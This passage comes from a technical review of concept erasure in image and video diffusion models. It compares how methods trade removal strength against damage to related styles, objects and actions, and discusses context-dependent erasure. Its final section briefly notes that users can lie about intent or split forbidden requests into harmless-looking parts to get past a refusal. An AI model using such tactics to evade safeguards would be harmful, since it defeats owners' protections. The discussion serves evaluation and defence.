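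The more likely trade-off is between preserving other abilities and withstanding recovery tests. On the benchmark's 200 ordinary prompts, UCE removes concepts well and keeps composition intact. It did badly in Lu and colleagues' recovery tests, where the most robust edits were also the least accurate on unrelated concepts. Nobody seems to have run a full set of recovery tests and a composition benchmark on the same edited models. VisualErase would be a good candidate, since its retention loss kept the FID almost unchanged.

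Results for one method also vary widely between studies. EraseDiff severely damaged the model in the nudity test, but in George and colleagues' experiments it was among the least damaging methods and erased only 39 per cent of objects. UCE removed nudity from 93.5 per cent of images here, but Moon and colleagues, who used different prompts, a broader category and a different detector, found that it reduced sexual, violent and similar content only from 65 to 60 per cent. An owner should treat a benchmark result as a measurement of one method at one strength on one kind of concept.

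### Where a concept ends

Some of this damage is clearly a mistake, such as losing bananas when erasing Pikachu. Other cases depend on what the owner intended. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch, and whether erasing Munch's should remove Van Gogh's. They note that current methods don't offer that degree of control. They also found that edits that make a concept less likely tend to affect related concepts more than edits that only redirect the prompt.

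Under model innocence, a model with Van Gogh erased should still be able to draw Munch, because a model trained on Munch but not on Van Gogh could. But this standard depends on which pictures are left out of training. Leaving out only Van Gogh's own paintings would keep those of his imitators, along with posters, film stills and mugs, while leaving out everything that resembles his work would also remove some of Munch's.

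Every edit therefore sets a boundary, even if its designer never chose one. The boundary is the threshold on CLIP similarity in TILDE, and it depends on the anchor in methods that redirect a concept to one. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared anchors for ten concepts and, like Bui and colleagues, found that closely related concepts work best. They recommend siblings, which belong to the same category as the erased concept but lack its defining features. SELECT uses one sibling as the anchor and treats the others as concepts to protect.

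Protecting a list of neighbours assumes that damage is concentrated near the erased concept. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found much more damage to neighbouring concepts than to random ones. But *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) finds that this concentration is weaker for artists' styles than for objects, so protecting a short list of similar painters would prevent less of the damage.

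Figures in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) fit this finding. With an existing method, AdaVD, the FID for Monet was 2.66 after erasing Van Gogh and 2.33 after erasing Picasso. For Caravaggio it was 6.84 and 7.05. The damage to each painter's style hardly depended on which style was erased. The paper's own method, CARE, accounts for the concepts to be kept when it calculates the edit. After Van Gogh was erased, the FID for Caravaggio was 4.80 with CARE, compared with 6.84 with AdaVD, and CARE's erasure was slightly stronger. Some of the damage to other styles is therefore avoidable, although the question about Munch remains unanswered.

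Removing actions raises the same problem. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tries to remove actions such as kicking from generated videos while keeping the person and the room. Interfering with the part of the model that tracks time removed the kick but also froze the camera and everything else. The paper's own method subtracts the action's contribution at each step of generation. In a blind comparison of how well the action was suppressed, volunteers preferred this method 58 per cent of the time and an earlier one 12 per cent. But it also changed the scene, and in one set of tests the edited videos had a structural similarity of only 0.31 to the originals, where identical videos score 1.

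### Letting the context decide

An owner may want some people to keep access to a concept. A museum might need an image in Van Gogh's style for a lesson on brushwork, and a living artist might want a model that only she can use to generate images in her own style. Unconditional erasure would serve neither, because it is designed to remove the style for every user.

In *ABCDE*, Liu and Zhang (2026) propose erasure that depends on the user's apparent intent. They built a benchmark around five artists' styles, with each style appearing in some contexts that call for removing it and others that call for keeping it. ABCDE had much higher precision (the share of suppressions that were warranted) than methods that always suppress the style, and its recall (the share of warranted suppressions it made) was strong.

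The advantage in precision comes partly from the design of the test. If half of the prompts call for removal, a method that always removes the style has 100 per cent recall but only 50 per cent precision. The comparison is still useful because it counts unnecessary suppression as an error, whereas most erasure benchmarks would count it as a success.

Context-dependent erasure requires judging a user's intent, and users can lie about it. Someone who wants to sell imitations can claim they are for a lesson. Shumailov and colleagues add that a refusal can reveal information, since refusing to explain one recipe suggests that it is worth looking for. They also warn that a user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless.

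These weaknesses matter more for sexual images of a real person, which hardly any context would justify, than for a painter's style, where a wrong decision produces another imitation. The approach also requires the concept to stay in the model, so, like an outside filter, it works only while the owner runs the service.
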